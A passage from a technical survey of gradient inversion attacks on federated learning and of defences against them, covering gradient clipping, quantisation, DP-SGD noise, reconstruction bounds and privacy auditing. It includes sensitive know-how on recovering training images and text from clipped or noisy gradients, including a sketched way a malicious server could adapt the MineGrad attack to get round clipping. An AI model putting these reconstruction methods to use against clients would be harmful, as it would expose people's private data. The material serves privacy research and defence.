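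If the client clips the gradients of the layer's weights and biases separately, the weight gradients shrink to 26% of their original size and the bias gradient to 25%. Dividing the first by the second then gives (0.21, 0.83, 0.52). If the input is an image, the result is the same picture, about 4% brighter.

Per-example clipping of a batch does little more against the algebraic attacks. It multiplies all of an example's δ values by the same number, so a neuron that was inactive for an example is still inactive, and the gradient still spans the same inputs. *SPEAR* and *DAGER* rely on these two properties. Peeling needs one more step, because the attacker has to subtract the clipped gradient of each example it recovers. It can compute the full gradient from its copy of the model and, if it knows C, clip it in the same way.

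Gradient matching also survives if the attacker uses the cosine distance of Geiping and colleagues, which ignores length, the only thing that clipping changes.

*Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (2022) tested clipping on an untrained ResNet-18, with one image per gradient and a clipping norm of 4. On small face images, the original Euclidean attack scored 6.8 dB and the cosine attack 12.7 dB. Of the four defences tested, only clipping left the cosine attack working. Noise, for example, cut its score to 3.1 dB.

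Euclidean matching can also be adapted to clipping. A clipped gradient has length C, so the attacker can measure C from the gradient it receives and clip its dummy gradients to the same length before comparing the two. The paper's own attack does this layer by layer, using Euclidean distance and an image generator. It reconstructed the faces with an LPIPS of 0.17, against 0.74 for the original attack. Part of this improvement comes from the generator, which produces realistic faces whatever the gradient contains.

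There is also a proof for a simple case. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, studied an attack on two-layer networks with random weights. Without any defence, the attack's error is at most of the order of

B · √(d/m)

where B is the batch size, d the number of values in each input and m the number of neurons. Clipping the gradient leaves this bound the same at every threshold.

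The same reasoning rules out any defence that changes only the gradient's scale. *SVDefense* (Luo, Yau and Song, 2025) makes this point about a scheme in which each client randomly varies its learning rate.

Limiting each entry separately would distort the ratios. With a limit of 0.1 per entry, the neuron's gradient becomes (−0.08, −0.1, −0.1) and −0.1, and the division gives (0.8, 1, 1). But private training requires a limit on the gradient's total length, and limiting entries is a poor substitute because a gradient with 11.7 million entries of at most 0.1 in magnitude can still have a length of 342.

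### What the limit achieves

Per-example clipping prevents one example from dominating the blend. Suppose the first of the two inputs above had δ = −40, because it was mislabelled or someone had deliberately enlarged its gradient. Without clipping, it would make up 99.75% of the blend, and the division would return it almost perfectly. Clipping with C = 0.1 would bring the blend back to about 50/50. The protection is weaker when a server has altered the model. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) shows that a layer's gradient can stay under the limit while a few neurons in it carry large, readable gradients.

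The clipping limit also determines how much noise is needed. If a client clips each example's gradient to norm C, adding or removing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, and the average over B examples by at most C/B, so the noise can be scaled to that maximum. Without clipping, the change has no maximum, so no fixed amount of noise is enough for every possible example.

If only the average gradient is clipped, one example with a very large gradient can reverse the average's direction and change the clipped result by up to 2C, where C is the clipping threshold, regardless of batch size. For a batch of 100, the noise would have to mask a change 200 times larger than under per-example clipping.

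Clipping also makes a given amount of noise more effective if the client clips before adding the noise. In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, the noise term in the attack's error grows by a factor of ‖g‖/C whenever the gradient is longer than C. Noise of 0.01 per entry on the neuron's clipped gradient adds as much error as noise of 0.056 on the original. Badiya and colleagues tested adding noise before clipping, which shrinks the signal and the noise together and leaves their ratio unchanged.

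### Clipping compared with other treatments

Du and colleagues compared clipping with three other ways of processing an update before sending it. In each round, a random 10% of 100 simulated clients trained for one pass over their data in batches of 10. The clients trained a ResNet-18 or a Swin vision transformer on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The server attacked the updates with a search over pixels, a search over the codes of an image generator, and ROG, an attack designed for gradients that clients have processed.

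The victim held only 10 images, while the other 99 clients held 500 each. With batches of 10, the victim took a single training step and sent what amounts to one gradient, which is the easiest case for an attacker. The four treatments were:

- quantisation, which rounds each entry to one of a few values (1 to 4 bits per entry, or only the sign);
- sparsification, which keeps the largest entries and sets the others to zero;
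- clipping, with C from 0.5 down to 0.01 for ResNet-18 and from 1 down to 0.1 for Swin;
- Gaussian noise, with multipliers of 0.05 to 0.25 for ResNet-18 and 0.005 to 0.05 for Swin.

For each treatment, they reported the setting that best balanced privacy and accuracy. They again counted an LPIPS below 0.1 as a leak, and they accepted an accuracy loss of up to 30%, which is generous.

Clipping performed worst, with almost no effect on the attacks even when it was strong enough to reduce accuracy significantly. Quantisation was the most effective defence. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100, rounding to 2 bits stopped the attacks and reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. The table shows the LPIPS of ROG's reconstructions, where higher means better protection.

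| Treatment | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Swin, CIFAR-10 | Swin, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.155 | 0.117 | 0.168 | 0.182 |
| Sparsification | 0.182 | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.091 |
| Clipping | 0.177 | 0.053 | 0.112 | 0.045 |
| Noise | 0.229 | 0.165 | 0.190 | 0.186 |

On CIFAR-100, ROG clearly defeated clipping on both networks. On CIFAR-10, its reconstructions scored above the 0.1 threshold, but the comparison does not include ROG's score without a defence, so the attack may do worse on that dataset even without clipping.

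Rounding works where clipping fails because it changes each entry separately. If the neuron's client sent only signs, all four entries would be −1 and the division would return (1, 1, 1), a white image. But rounding offers no guarantee of protection. Du and colleagues acknowledge that ROG's developers had found clipping and compression ineffective, and attribute the disagreement to a lack of thorough testing in a practical federated setting. Luo and colleagues describe an attack that trains a network to invert gradients reduced to their signs, although the attacker needs to know how the client's data is distributed.

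Clipping alone also failed to protect text: Shrikanth and colleagues recovered the same 100 of 128 sentences with it as without it.

### An attack that clipping stopped

However, clipping gradients to 1 stopped the attack in *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026), which targets LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In LoRA, a client freezes a pretrained model and trains only small matrices added to some of its layers. The attack uses a malicious server that alters both the frozen model and the added matrices. It recovered 16-token texts accurately even when clients instead added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every entry of the gradient.

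Sami and colleagues conclude that clipping could be a better defence than noise, but they do not explain the failure. Their derivation suggests a reason. The server sets up the model so that each column g of a matrix's gradient is a multiple k of the vector for one token. That vector is the sum of the word's own vector x and a vector e that marks its position in the text, so the server computes

x = g/k − e

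The server chose the values that determine k, so it knows k in advance. It also chose e, which has one entry of 100 and one of −100, while the entries of x lie between −1 and 1.

With the paper's settings, k is about 3 and each column's gradient has a length of more than 400, so sixteen such columns have a total length of roughly 1,700. Clipping the total length to 1 therefore divides every entry by about 1,700. The server still divides by 3 and subtracts e, so it subtracts 100 from an entry that is now about 0.06. The result is practically −e, with almost no trace of the word.

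A server that expected clipping could correct for it. It knows that one entry of the token's vector is 100 plus a number between −1 and 1, so it can divide the matching entry of the clipped column by 100 to get the new scale to within 1%. Using this scale in place of k, it recovers every entry of x accurately except the two that e had made large. Sami and colleagues did not test such a server, but they did test the attack on clients that used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry separately. Adam distorts the gradient more than clipping does, and the clients' first update contained little more than the gradient's signs. The server still recovered every token of the 16-token texts by comparing directions. Clipping alone would therefore probably not stop an adapted version of the attack.

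The large norm of these gradients also explains why noise failed. Noise of 1 per entry is small relative to a gradient with a norm of 1,700, but it would obscure a gradient that the client had first clipped to a norm of 1.

An attacker can also avoid the limit by spreading the data it extracts over many rounds, which keeps each round's gradient small. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) describes an attack of this kind that remained effective at clipping norms of 1 and 5.

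### Bias

If a client computes one gradient over all its data and clips it, the gradient keeps its direction and training only slows down. No step can be longer than the learning rate times C, so a model that starts 10 units from the best parameters, with a learning rate of 0.1 and C = 0.1, needs at least 1,000 steps. As training converges, the gradients get shorter, and once they are shorter than C, clipping no longer changes them.

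Per-example clipping can change where training converges. Suppose a model has one parameter w and ten examples, nine with a loss of ½w² and one with a loss of ½(w − 10)². The gradients are w for each of the nine and w − 10 for the tenth, so the average gradient is w − 1 and the average loss is lowest at w = 1. At w = 1, the nine gradients of 1 balance the single gradient of −9. With a clipping threshold of C = 0.5, clipping reduces the tenth gradient to −0.5, and training converges to w = 0.056, where 9 × 0.056 ≈ 0.5. With C = 3 it converges to 0.33, and it reaches 1 only if C is at least 9.

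Koloskova and colleagues worked out how large this error can be in general. Let s be the standard deviation of the individual gradients around their average. Training with clipped gradients is only certain to reach a point where the true average gradient has a length of about

min(s, s²/C)

They also proved that no analysis can improve this bound by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions about the data. Neither a smaller learning rate nor longer training removes the bias. Once C exceeds s, doubling C halves the bound.

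A larger batch reduces clipping bias if the client clips the averaged gradient, because an average over 100 examples has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single gradient. It does not help with per-example clipping, since the client clips before averaging. *Clip21* (2023) notes that clipping after averaging avoids severe bias. Clipping the average harms accuracy less, but it does not limit any one example's influence.

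Clipping whole updates has a similar problem. In the earlier example of client drift, two clients pulled the model towards 0 and 10, and the best value was 8. If the server starts at w = 2 and each client clips its update to a length of 1, one sends −1 and the other +1. The average is zero, so the model never moves from 2.

Clipping mostly harms the model's performance on unusual data. The tenth example above stands for a rare case, and clipping makes the model nearly ignore it. Koloskova and colleagues cite experiments in which DP-SGD affected fairness because under-represented classes had larger gradients. Those experiments combined clipping with noise, so they don't show how much of the harm came from clipping alone.

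*U-Clip* (Elesedy and Hutter, 2023) reduces the bias from clipping by saving the part of each gradient that clipping removes and adding it to the next gradient before clipping again. The total bias then stays below a constant, so the average bias per step shrinks towards zero. However, this makes privacy harder to protect, because if C = 0.1, an example with a gradient of length 5 could influence updates for about 50 steps, and the noise would have to account for all of them.

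### Choosing C and computing per-example gradients

If C is too high, the client rarely clips anything, and noise matched to C is larger than necessary. If C is too low, the bias grows. Koloskova and colleagues found in experiments that with a small C, training depends on the product of C and the learning rate, which is the length of a clipped step. So when the client clips nearly every gradient, halving C and doubling the learning rate changes almost nothing, even with noise, because the noise shrinks along with C.

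No single clipping norm C suits every model, and the tests above used values from 0.01 to 5. Gradients shorten as a model learns, so a norm that clips almost everything in the first round may clip little later. Some results are also hard to interpret, because a test at C = 4 does not measure the effect of clipping if the gradients were already shorter than 4.

Clipping a batch's average gradient or a whole update takes one length calculation and one multiplication per entry. Clipping each example's gradient takes more computing resources, because ordinary training works backwards through the network for the whole batch at once and produces only the sum of the examples' gradients. For a model with 11.7 million parameters stored at four bytes each, one gradient takes up about 47 MB, so 100 separate gradients need 4.7 GB. Processing the examples in small groups saves memory but gives up much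 of the speed of parallel hardware.

In a fully connected layer there is a shortcut. The gradient of one example is the product of its δ values and its input, so its length is

‖δ‖ · √(‖x‖² + 1)

where the 1 accounts for the bias. For the example neuron this is 0.4 × √1.93 = 0.556, as before. The client can work out every example's length this way, weight each example's error by its clipping factor and run the backward pass again to get the clipped sum directly. This takes roughly one extra backward pass and very little memory. Convolutional layers need more work because they apply the same weights at many positions. Batch normalisation, which rescales each example using statistics of the whole batch, rules out per-example clipping, since no example then has a gradient of its own.

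## Added noise and the guarantee it gives

Clipping alone leaves the input readable, but it limits how much any example can contribute, so the client can add enough random noise to hide that contribution. This gives a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) set out the standard method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent).

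### One step of DP-SGD

In each training step, the client does the following:

1. It draws a batch by including each of its N examples independently with probability q.
2. It computes the gradient of each example in the batch separately.
3. It clips each gradient to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds an independent random number to every entry of the sum. The random numbers come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC.
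5. It divides the result by the expected batch size, B = qN.
6. It updates the model with this noisy average.

As a formula:

w_new = w − (η/B) · (Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise)

The noise multiplier σ sets the noise relative to the clipping norm C. Doubling C doubles both the largest possible contribution and the noise, so privacy depends on σ and not on C.

With C = 0.1, the neuron's clipped weight gradients were (−0.0144, −0.0576, −0.0360) and its bias gradient was −0.0720. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 (σ = 0.01) and the four random draws are 0.6, −1.1, 0.4 and 0.9 times that. The attacker receives (−0.0138, −0.0587, −0.0356) and −0.0711, and dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (0.19, 0.83, 0.50). The true input was (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), so the picture is still readable. With a standard deviation of 0.1 (σ = 1) and the same draws, the attacker receives (0.0456,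 −0.1676, 0.0040) and 0.0180. The division then gives (2.53, −9.31, 0.22), and the first two values are not possible brightnesses.

The same noise protects an image much less against an attacker who is checking a short list of candidates than against one who is searching from scratch. In a model with 11.7 million parameters, noise of 0.1 per entry has a total length of about 342, far longer than the example's clipped gradient. But an attacker with a candidate image can compute the gradient it would have produced and measure how far the received gradient extends in that direction. The noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the same size as the signal.

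### The definition

A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The output is everything an observer sees, which in DP-SGD means the noisy gradients from every step as well as the final model. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7. If an attacker would reach some conclusion 1% of the time when a certain photograph was left out of training, they would reach it at most about 2.7% of the time (plus δ) when it was included. The same limit applies if the two cases are swapped.

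The allowance δ must be very small. A procedure that published each example outright with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. With a million examples and δ = 10⁻⁶, it would publish one example on average. Abadi and colleagues therefore recommend a δ smaller than one divided by the number of examples. Pure ε-differential privacy is the stricter case in which δ is zero.

No computation on the output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. Gradient inversion does not, so the guarantee covers it, along with any future attack that doesn't either. The guarantee also holds whatever the attacker knows from other sources.

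For a single step on the whole dataset, a noise multiplier of

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

is enough when ε is below 1. At δ = 10⁻⁵, an ε of 0.5 takes a σ of about 9.7. The neuron's noise was much weaker than that. An exact calculation for σ = 1 gives an ε of about 4.4, and for σ = 0.01, where the picture stayed readable, an ε above 5,000.

### Why losses add up over steps

The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the example to its probability without it. The noise in each step is independent, so the probabilities of a sequence of outputs multiply and the privacy losses add. If each step is ε-differentially private, T steps together are at worst Tε-differentially private.

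That worst case is rare. The loss in each step is random and sometimes negative, because the noise sometimes makes a present example look absent. A total near Tε would need bad luck in almost every step. Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant, a method that follows the distribution of the loss instead of its maximum, and showed that ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps:

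ε ≈ q · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / σ

"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" gives the example of a run of 10,000 steps with σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 1% of the examples in each batch. The best earlier method gave an ε of 9.34, and the paper's method, the moments accountant, gave 1.26. The improvement comes entirely from the calculation, since the training and the noise are the same in both cases.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) makes the addition simpler because it measures privacy loss with a single number, ρ, which adds up exactly over steps. When every example takes part in every step, each step has ρ = 1/(2σ²), so T steps have a total ρ of T/(2σ²). A hundred steps at σ = 10 give a total of 0.5, the same as one step at σ = 1.

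Privacy loss has to rise as more noisy gradients are released, because an attacker can average out the noise. Suppose the neuron's bias gradient is −0.072 and the attacker receives it 10,000 times, each time with fresh noise of standard deviation 0.1. The average has noise of only 0.1/√10,000 = 0.001, and the picture is readable again. In real training the gradient changes as the model changes, but an attacker who sees the model at every step can work out how a candidate's gradient would have changed and combine the evidence across steps.

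To keep ρ constant over T steps, the client has to multiply σ by √T. For 10,000 steps, this raises the noise per entry from 0.1 to 10, and averaging over the steps only brings it back to 0.1. *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates* (2026) analyses this situation, in which a fixed privacy budget means that more releases require more noise in each. The attacker's gain then depends on whether the releases reflect different aspects of the record or repeat the same one.

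### From ε to the chance of a correct guess

The definition compares two probabilities, but a person whose photograph is in the training data wants to know whether someone could rebuild it. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, connected the two. Their attacker knows the training algorithm, the released model and every training example except one, and tries to reconstruct that one. Let κ be the chance that the attacker's best guess would be close enough without seeing the model. If training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, the chance of success after seeing the model is at most

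κ · e^ε

Suppose a training photograph shows a car whose number plate has four unknown digits, so κ is 1 in 10,000. At ε = 1, the chance of recovering the digits is at most 0.027%. At ε = 8, it is at most 30%. Above ε = 9.2, the bound exceeds 100% and so no longer limits the chance of recovery.

The protection a given ε offers depends heavily on κ. At ε = 2, the attacker recovers the plate at most 0.07% of the time, but an attacker who has narrowed the possibilities to two can be right up to 88% of the time. Balle and colleagues also proved that, conversely, a procedure that prevents exact reconstruction well enough for every possible pair of candidates must be differentially private.

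Even a very large ε can prevent reconstruction if the attacker knows almost nothing about the data. If the attacker knows only that a record of d numbers lies somewhere in a ball of radius 1, the chance of guessing it to within a distance of 0.5 is at most 0.5^d. For a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, that is about e^−2,129, so even an ε of 100 leaves the attacker no realistic chance. Real photographs are far more predictable than random points in a ball, so this calculation greatly overstates how well they are protected.

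The formula κ·e^ε does not apply directly to DP-SGD, because Gaussian noise never gives pure differential privacy. For zCDP, Balle and colleagues proved a different limit, which holds when ρ is below ln(1/κ):

exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²)

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, tightened it by working directly from the distribution of the noise. They compare what an observer sees when the example is absent with what the observer sees when it is present, and find the largest probability that any attack could gain. When every example is in every batch, their limit reduces to

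Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table applies both formulas to the number plate, with σ = 10 and the photograph in every batch. The ε column assumes δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Steps | ρ | ε | Limit from Balle and colleagues | Limit from Hayes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.44% | 0.33% |
| 400 | 2 | 10.0 | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| 900 | 4.5 | 16.7 | 43% | 24% |
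| 1,600 | 8 | 24.4 | 96% | 61% |

The photograph is well protected after 100 steps, and after 1,600 steps of the same noise it may have very little protection left.

### The same ε with different protection

The 24% limit is informative only if some attack comes near it. Hayes and colleagues built one for an attacker who sees every noisy gradient and has a shortlist that includes the true example. The attacker subtracts the gradients of the examples it already knows. For each candidate, it computes the clipped gradient at every step, takes the dot product with what remains of the noisy gradient, and sums the results over all steps. It then guesses the candidate with the highest total. Each step adds C² on average for the true candidate and about zero for an unrelated one, with noise of standard deviation σC². Over T steps, the signal therefore grows in proportion to T and the noise in proportion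 to √T, the same averaging effect as before.

With a shortlist of ten, a blind guess is right 10% of the time. Hayes and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits for 100 steps with different sampling probabilities q, adjusting σ to keep the guarantee at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Sampling probability | Highest possible success | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 20% | about 15% |
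| 0.99 | about 35% | about 32% |

The attack came within three to five percentage points of the limit, so there is little room for a better attack or a tighter proof. The gap widened for longer shortlists and larger values of ε, but stayed fairly small for ε below 10 and shortlists of up to about 1,000 candidates.

The two rows have the same ε and δ, yet the attack succeeded twice as often in the second. With q = 0.99 the target contributes to almost every step, while with q = 0.01 it contributes to about one step in a hundred, and the attacker does not know which (random sampling is covered below). An ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ mostly reflects very rare outcomes, whereas the success of a guess depends on much more common ones. A published guarantee should therefore include σ, q and the number of steps, because a reader can work out the reconstruction risk from those but not from ε alone.

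An attacker without a shortlist does much worse. Hayes and colleagues also ran a gradient-matching attack on the noisy gradients of full-batch training. It began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on small colour photographs. At large ε, its error was still orders of magnitude lower than that of Balle and colleagues' attack, which used only the final model. Balle and colleagues had found that a large ε was enough to stop their attack. That finding applies to someone who downloads a finished model, and is weaker evidence about a server that sees every update.

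### How large the error must be

The chance of an exact match is a natural measure for a number plate, but less so for an age or a photograph, where a near miss can also do harm. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, bounded the attacker's average squared error instead. For a single number that can vary over a range R, the error is at least

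R² / (4 · (e^ε − 1))

Here ε refers to Rényi differential privacy of order 2, a variant that limits the average of the squared probability ratio. Every purely ε-differentially private procedure satisfies it too. For a value between 0 and 100 and ε = 2, the squared error is at least 391, so the attacker's estimates are typically off by almost 20. That could be good protection for someone's age, even though the same ε offers poor protection against an attacker who only has to choose between two candidates.

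This simple form holds only for unbiased attackers, whose guesses would average out to the truth over many repeated attacks. Guo and colleagues also give a general version that accounts for bias, but they tested the bounds only for unbiased attackers. They acknowledge that real attacks are biased because they use prior knowledge, such as the smoothness of images.

The difference matters in their first experiment, on a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Their second bound, which uses Fisher information (a measure of how strongly the released model depends on small changes in one example), put the squared error per pixel above 1 for every training image. They treat 1 as perfect privacy. But pixels run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who ignores the model and guesses mid-grey for every pixel has a squared error of at most 0.25. The bound is correct for unbiased attackers, but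 it does not limit all attackers.

The Fisher measure is more useful for comparing examples. Guo and colleagues trained a model with almost no noise and attacked every image. The attack recovered the images with the highest Fisher leakage perfectly and those with the lowest not at all. On small colour photographs, the most exposed images were atypical ones that even people found hard to classify. The peeling attack on large batches also recovered unusual images first. The measure needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large models, and the scores have to stay secret because they depend on the data.

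Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, derived a bound that also covers biased attackers. They calculate the most information, in bits, that training can reveal about one example, and compare it with how unpredictable the examples are to begin with. This maximum depends only on the sampling probabilities and noise multipliers, so a developer can compute it before training. For example, one step on the whole dataset with σ = 1 reveals at most 0.72 bits, while determining four unknown random digits takes 13.3 bits. A hundred such steps could reveal up to 72 bits, which would be more than enough to determine the digits.

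The result is a ratio of the attacker's error to the error of a guess from general knowledge of the data, so 1 means that the attacker does no better than guessing. At ε = 8, the lower bound on this ratio was between 0.68 and 0.75 on four image datasets. On a set of celebrity faces at ε = 16, it was 0.51 measured in pixels and 0.59 measured with LPIPS features. These are averages over all examples, and some individual images in the tests fell below them. Real attacks also did worse than the bound allows. It is loose mostly because the calculation breaks an image into blocks and assumes that each block could receive all the leaked information.

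### Where to add the noise

Abadi and colleagues considered a single party that holds all the data. In federated learning, who the noise protects against depends on whether the clients or the server add it (see the first section). Clients can add noise either to the finished update or during each step of local training.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning*, distinguish three places where gradients can leak. An attacker can read each client's update at the server, the finished update on the client's device before it leaves, or the gradients of single examples on the device during training. In *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* (2023), Wei, Liu and colleagues tested the placements of noise against all three attacks, with C = 4 and σ = 6. The table shows the reconstruction error on handwritten digits. Higher error means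 better protection.

| Who adds the noise | Update read at the server | Update read on the device | Single gradients read during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.0008 |
| The server | 0.699 | 0.155 | 0.0008 |
| The client, to its finished update | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.0008 |
| The client, in every local step | 0.937 | 0.937 | 0.942 |

The server's score of 0.699 in the first column applies to an intruder who reads the updates after the server has clipped them and added noise. In the 2021 description of the method, the server receives the raw updates and performs both steps itself. An honest-but-curious server therefore reads the updates before they are protected, and its relevant score is 0.155, as if there were no noise.

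The last column describes a rarer situation, in which an attacker can read a phone's memory during training. Such an attacker can probably read the photographs as well. The protection also depends on when the attacker reads the memory, because the algorithm in the 2023 paper adds noise only after the client has computed and clipped the individual gradients. Until then, the gradients are in memory without noise.

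The total noise is larger when the clients add it than when the server does. If 100 clients each add independent noise of standard deviation σC to their updates, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 10σC, ten times what the server would have added for the same protection of the published model. Clients can avoid most of this extra noise by each adding a smaller share, but this requires secure aggregation.

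The placement of clipping and noise also determines what the guarantee covers. Applying them to a client's whole update protects everything the client contributed, while applying them at the level of individual examples protects one example at a time.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits what an attacker learns because a record was in the training data, but not what they learn from other people's records. Suppose a model trained on 10,000 other patients shows that nearly everyone who takes two particular medicines has diabetes. Anyone who knows that a patient takes both can infer the diagnosis, whether or not that patient's record was in the data. Balle and colleagues' formula includes this knowledge in κ. If it raises the chance of a blind guess from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the bound no longer limits anything at an ε of 2.3 instead of 9.2. Bourne and Allison's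 ratio can also be close to 1 when the attacker's guess is very accurate, because it measures only what training adds to the guess.

Related records also weaken the guarantee. If one person contributes k records, pure ε-differential privacy for each record gives only kε-differential privacy for all of them together. Twenty photographs of the same face at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 20, which puts no useful limit on an attacker's chance of recovering the face, even if that chance starts at one in 100 million. Wei and colleagues, whose handwritten-digit clients held 500 images each, report an ε of 0.82 for noise in every local step. They argue that this also protects whole clients, but a guarantee for one image gives a client almost no protection when extended to all 500.

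The proofs about informed attackers do not remove this problem. Balle and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every other record, so if those records include nearly identical photographs of the same person, κ is already close to 1 before training starts. Bourne and Allison assume that the records are independent, but family photographs and messages in one conversation are not independent.

The guarantee also depends on calculating ε correctly. Wei and colleagues' 2023 method scales the noise to the longest clipped gradient in the batch, to avoid adding more noise than necessary, and they report the same ε as for noise scaled to a fixed C. But the standard calculation requires a scale that does not depend on the data. If every gradient in a batch has a length of 0.1, adding an example whose gradient has a length of 4 makes the noise up to 40 times larger. An observer can detect the unusual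 example by measuring the noise level across thousands of entries, and the reported ε does not account for this.

Mistakes in code have the same effect. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, and found 13 violations of the privacy guarantees. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record and reuses the same random results in both runs. Parts of the program that should not depend on the data must then behave identically, and the inputs to each noise step must differ by no more than the program declares. They report that most violations come from the code around the noise and rarely from the noise generator itself. Typical errors are underestimating how much one record can change a result, adding noise of the wrong size and letting information bypass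 the noise. Clipping a batch's average gradient instead of each example's is an error of the first type, and it leaves the noise far too small, as the section on clipping explains.

Developers can also check their system by attacking it. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, an attacker trying to tell whether a record was in the training data can correctly detect members at a rate of at most e^ε times the false alarm rate, plus δ. If an attack detects half of the members with 1% false alarms, the true ε is at least 3.9, and a claim of ε = 1 is false. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) reports that manual and automated checks have both found bugs in DP-SGD implementations, and that tools that only inspect the code struggle with an algorithm this complex. A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, since a stronger attack might still expose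 an error.

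## How much noise stops reconstruction, and what it costs in accuracy

ε can be calculated from the noise multiplier, the sampling probability and the number of steps, but most experiments on gradient inversion report a simpler measure, the standard deviation of the noise on each gradient entry. Wei and colleagues' settings of C = 4 and σ = 6 give a standard deviation of 24, while many tests of attacks go no higher than 0.1. Neither number means much unless the size of the gradient is also known.

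### Comparing noise levels

If a gradient has p entries and each receives independent noise of standard deviation s, the noise has a total length of about s√p. The useful quantity is that length relative to the clean gradient:

R = s√p / ‖g‖

The cosine similarity between the clean and noisy gradients is roughly 1/√(1 + R²), where R is the length of the noise divided by the length of the clean gradient. For a gradient with 3.5 million entries, noise with a standard deviation of s = 0.01 per entry has a length of about 19. If the clean gradient has length 100, the similarity is 0.98 and the noise barely changes the gradient's direction. If it has length 1, the similarity is 0.05. Gradient lengths do vary this much, because gradients shrink as a model learns and a malicious server can inflate them, as Sami and colleagues' attack did.

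Clipping before adding noise limits the clean gradient's norm to C, so R is at least σ√p. R remains unknown if clipping happens after the noise is added.

R applies to an attacker who needs the whole gradient. For an attacker who is only checking one candidate image, the relevant ratio is s/‖g‖, which equals σ for a gradient clipped to C. The effect of a given amount of noise also depends on whether the client adds it to the sum or the average, since noise of 0.01 on the average of 100 example gradients is the same as noise of 1 on their sum.

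Three sets of tests from 2025 and 2026 show the problem. Badiya and colleagues attacked a vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA, Luo and colleagues used noise as a baseline for their own defence, and *AEGIS* (2026) tested noise as a defence against text recovery.

| Test | Noise per entry | Entries in the gradient | Total length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badiya and colleagues, vision transformer | 0.01 and 0.1 | 3.5 million | 19 and 187 |
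| Luo and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 0.03 | about 11 million | about 100 |
| *AEGIS*, GPT-2 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 124 million | 11 to 1,100 |
| *AEGIS*, LLaMA-2-7B | 0.001 to 0.1 | 7 billion | 84 to 8,400 |

To rank these tests by strength, a reader would also need the length of each clean gradient.

### Tests on images and text

Badiya and colleagues tested attacks on an easy target, the gradient of a single 32×32 image. They compared an existing attack that uses an image generator with their own version, which also uses the gradients of added position parameters. The table shows SSIM, where 1 means identical images.

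| Defence | Generator attack | With position gradients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Clipping to 4.0 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Noise of 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Noise, then clipping | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Noise of 0.01 removed most of the new attack's advantage, and noise of 0.1 stopped both attacks. Clipping after adding the noise gave no further protection, as expected from the ratio.

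Luo and colleagues ran the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues on 128 images, with one image per gradient, in the first round of training. Gaussian noise of 0.03 lowered the PSNR from 23.9 to 12.8 dB on CIFAR-10 and from 36.9 to 12.1 dB on handwritten characters. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so an attacker who ignored the gradient and guessed the average colour everywhere would score about 12 dB, only slightly worse than the attack did with noise.

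Whether noise appears to work can depend on the score used. When Luo and colleagues attacked a vision transformer on larger photographs, the PSNR was 11.5 dB without a defence and 11.7 dB with Gaussian noise, because the attack matched pixels poorly even without the noise. The LPIPS rose from 0.35 to 0.66, so the noise did remove structure that a viewer would notice.

Text is harder to protect. *AEGIS* reports tests of the *DAGER* attack against noise of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 on three language models and two collections of text. The score is ROUGE-1, which counts recovered words regardless of order. With noise of 0.001 on LLaMA-2-7B, the attack scored 0.51 on encyclopaedia text and 0.05 on film reviews. No noise level brought any model's average score across the two collections below 0.05, the paper's threshold for a failed attack. With noise of 0.1, GPT-2 no longer trained stably on the film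 reviews.

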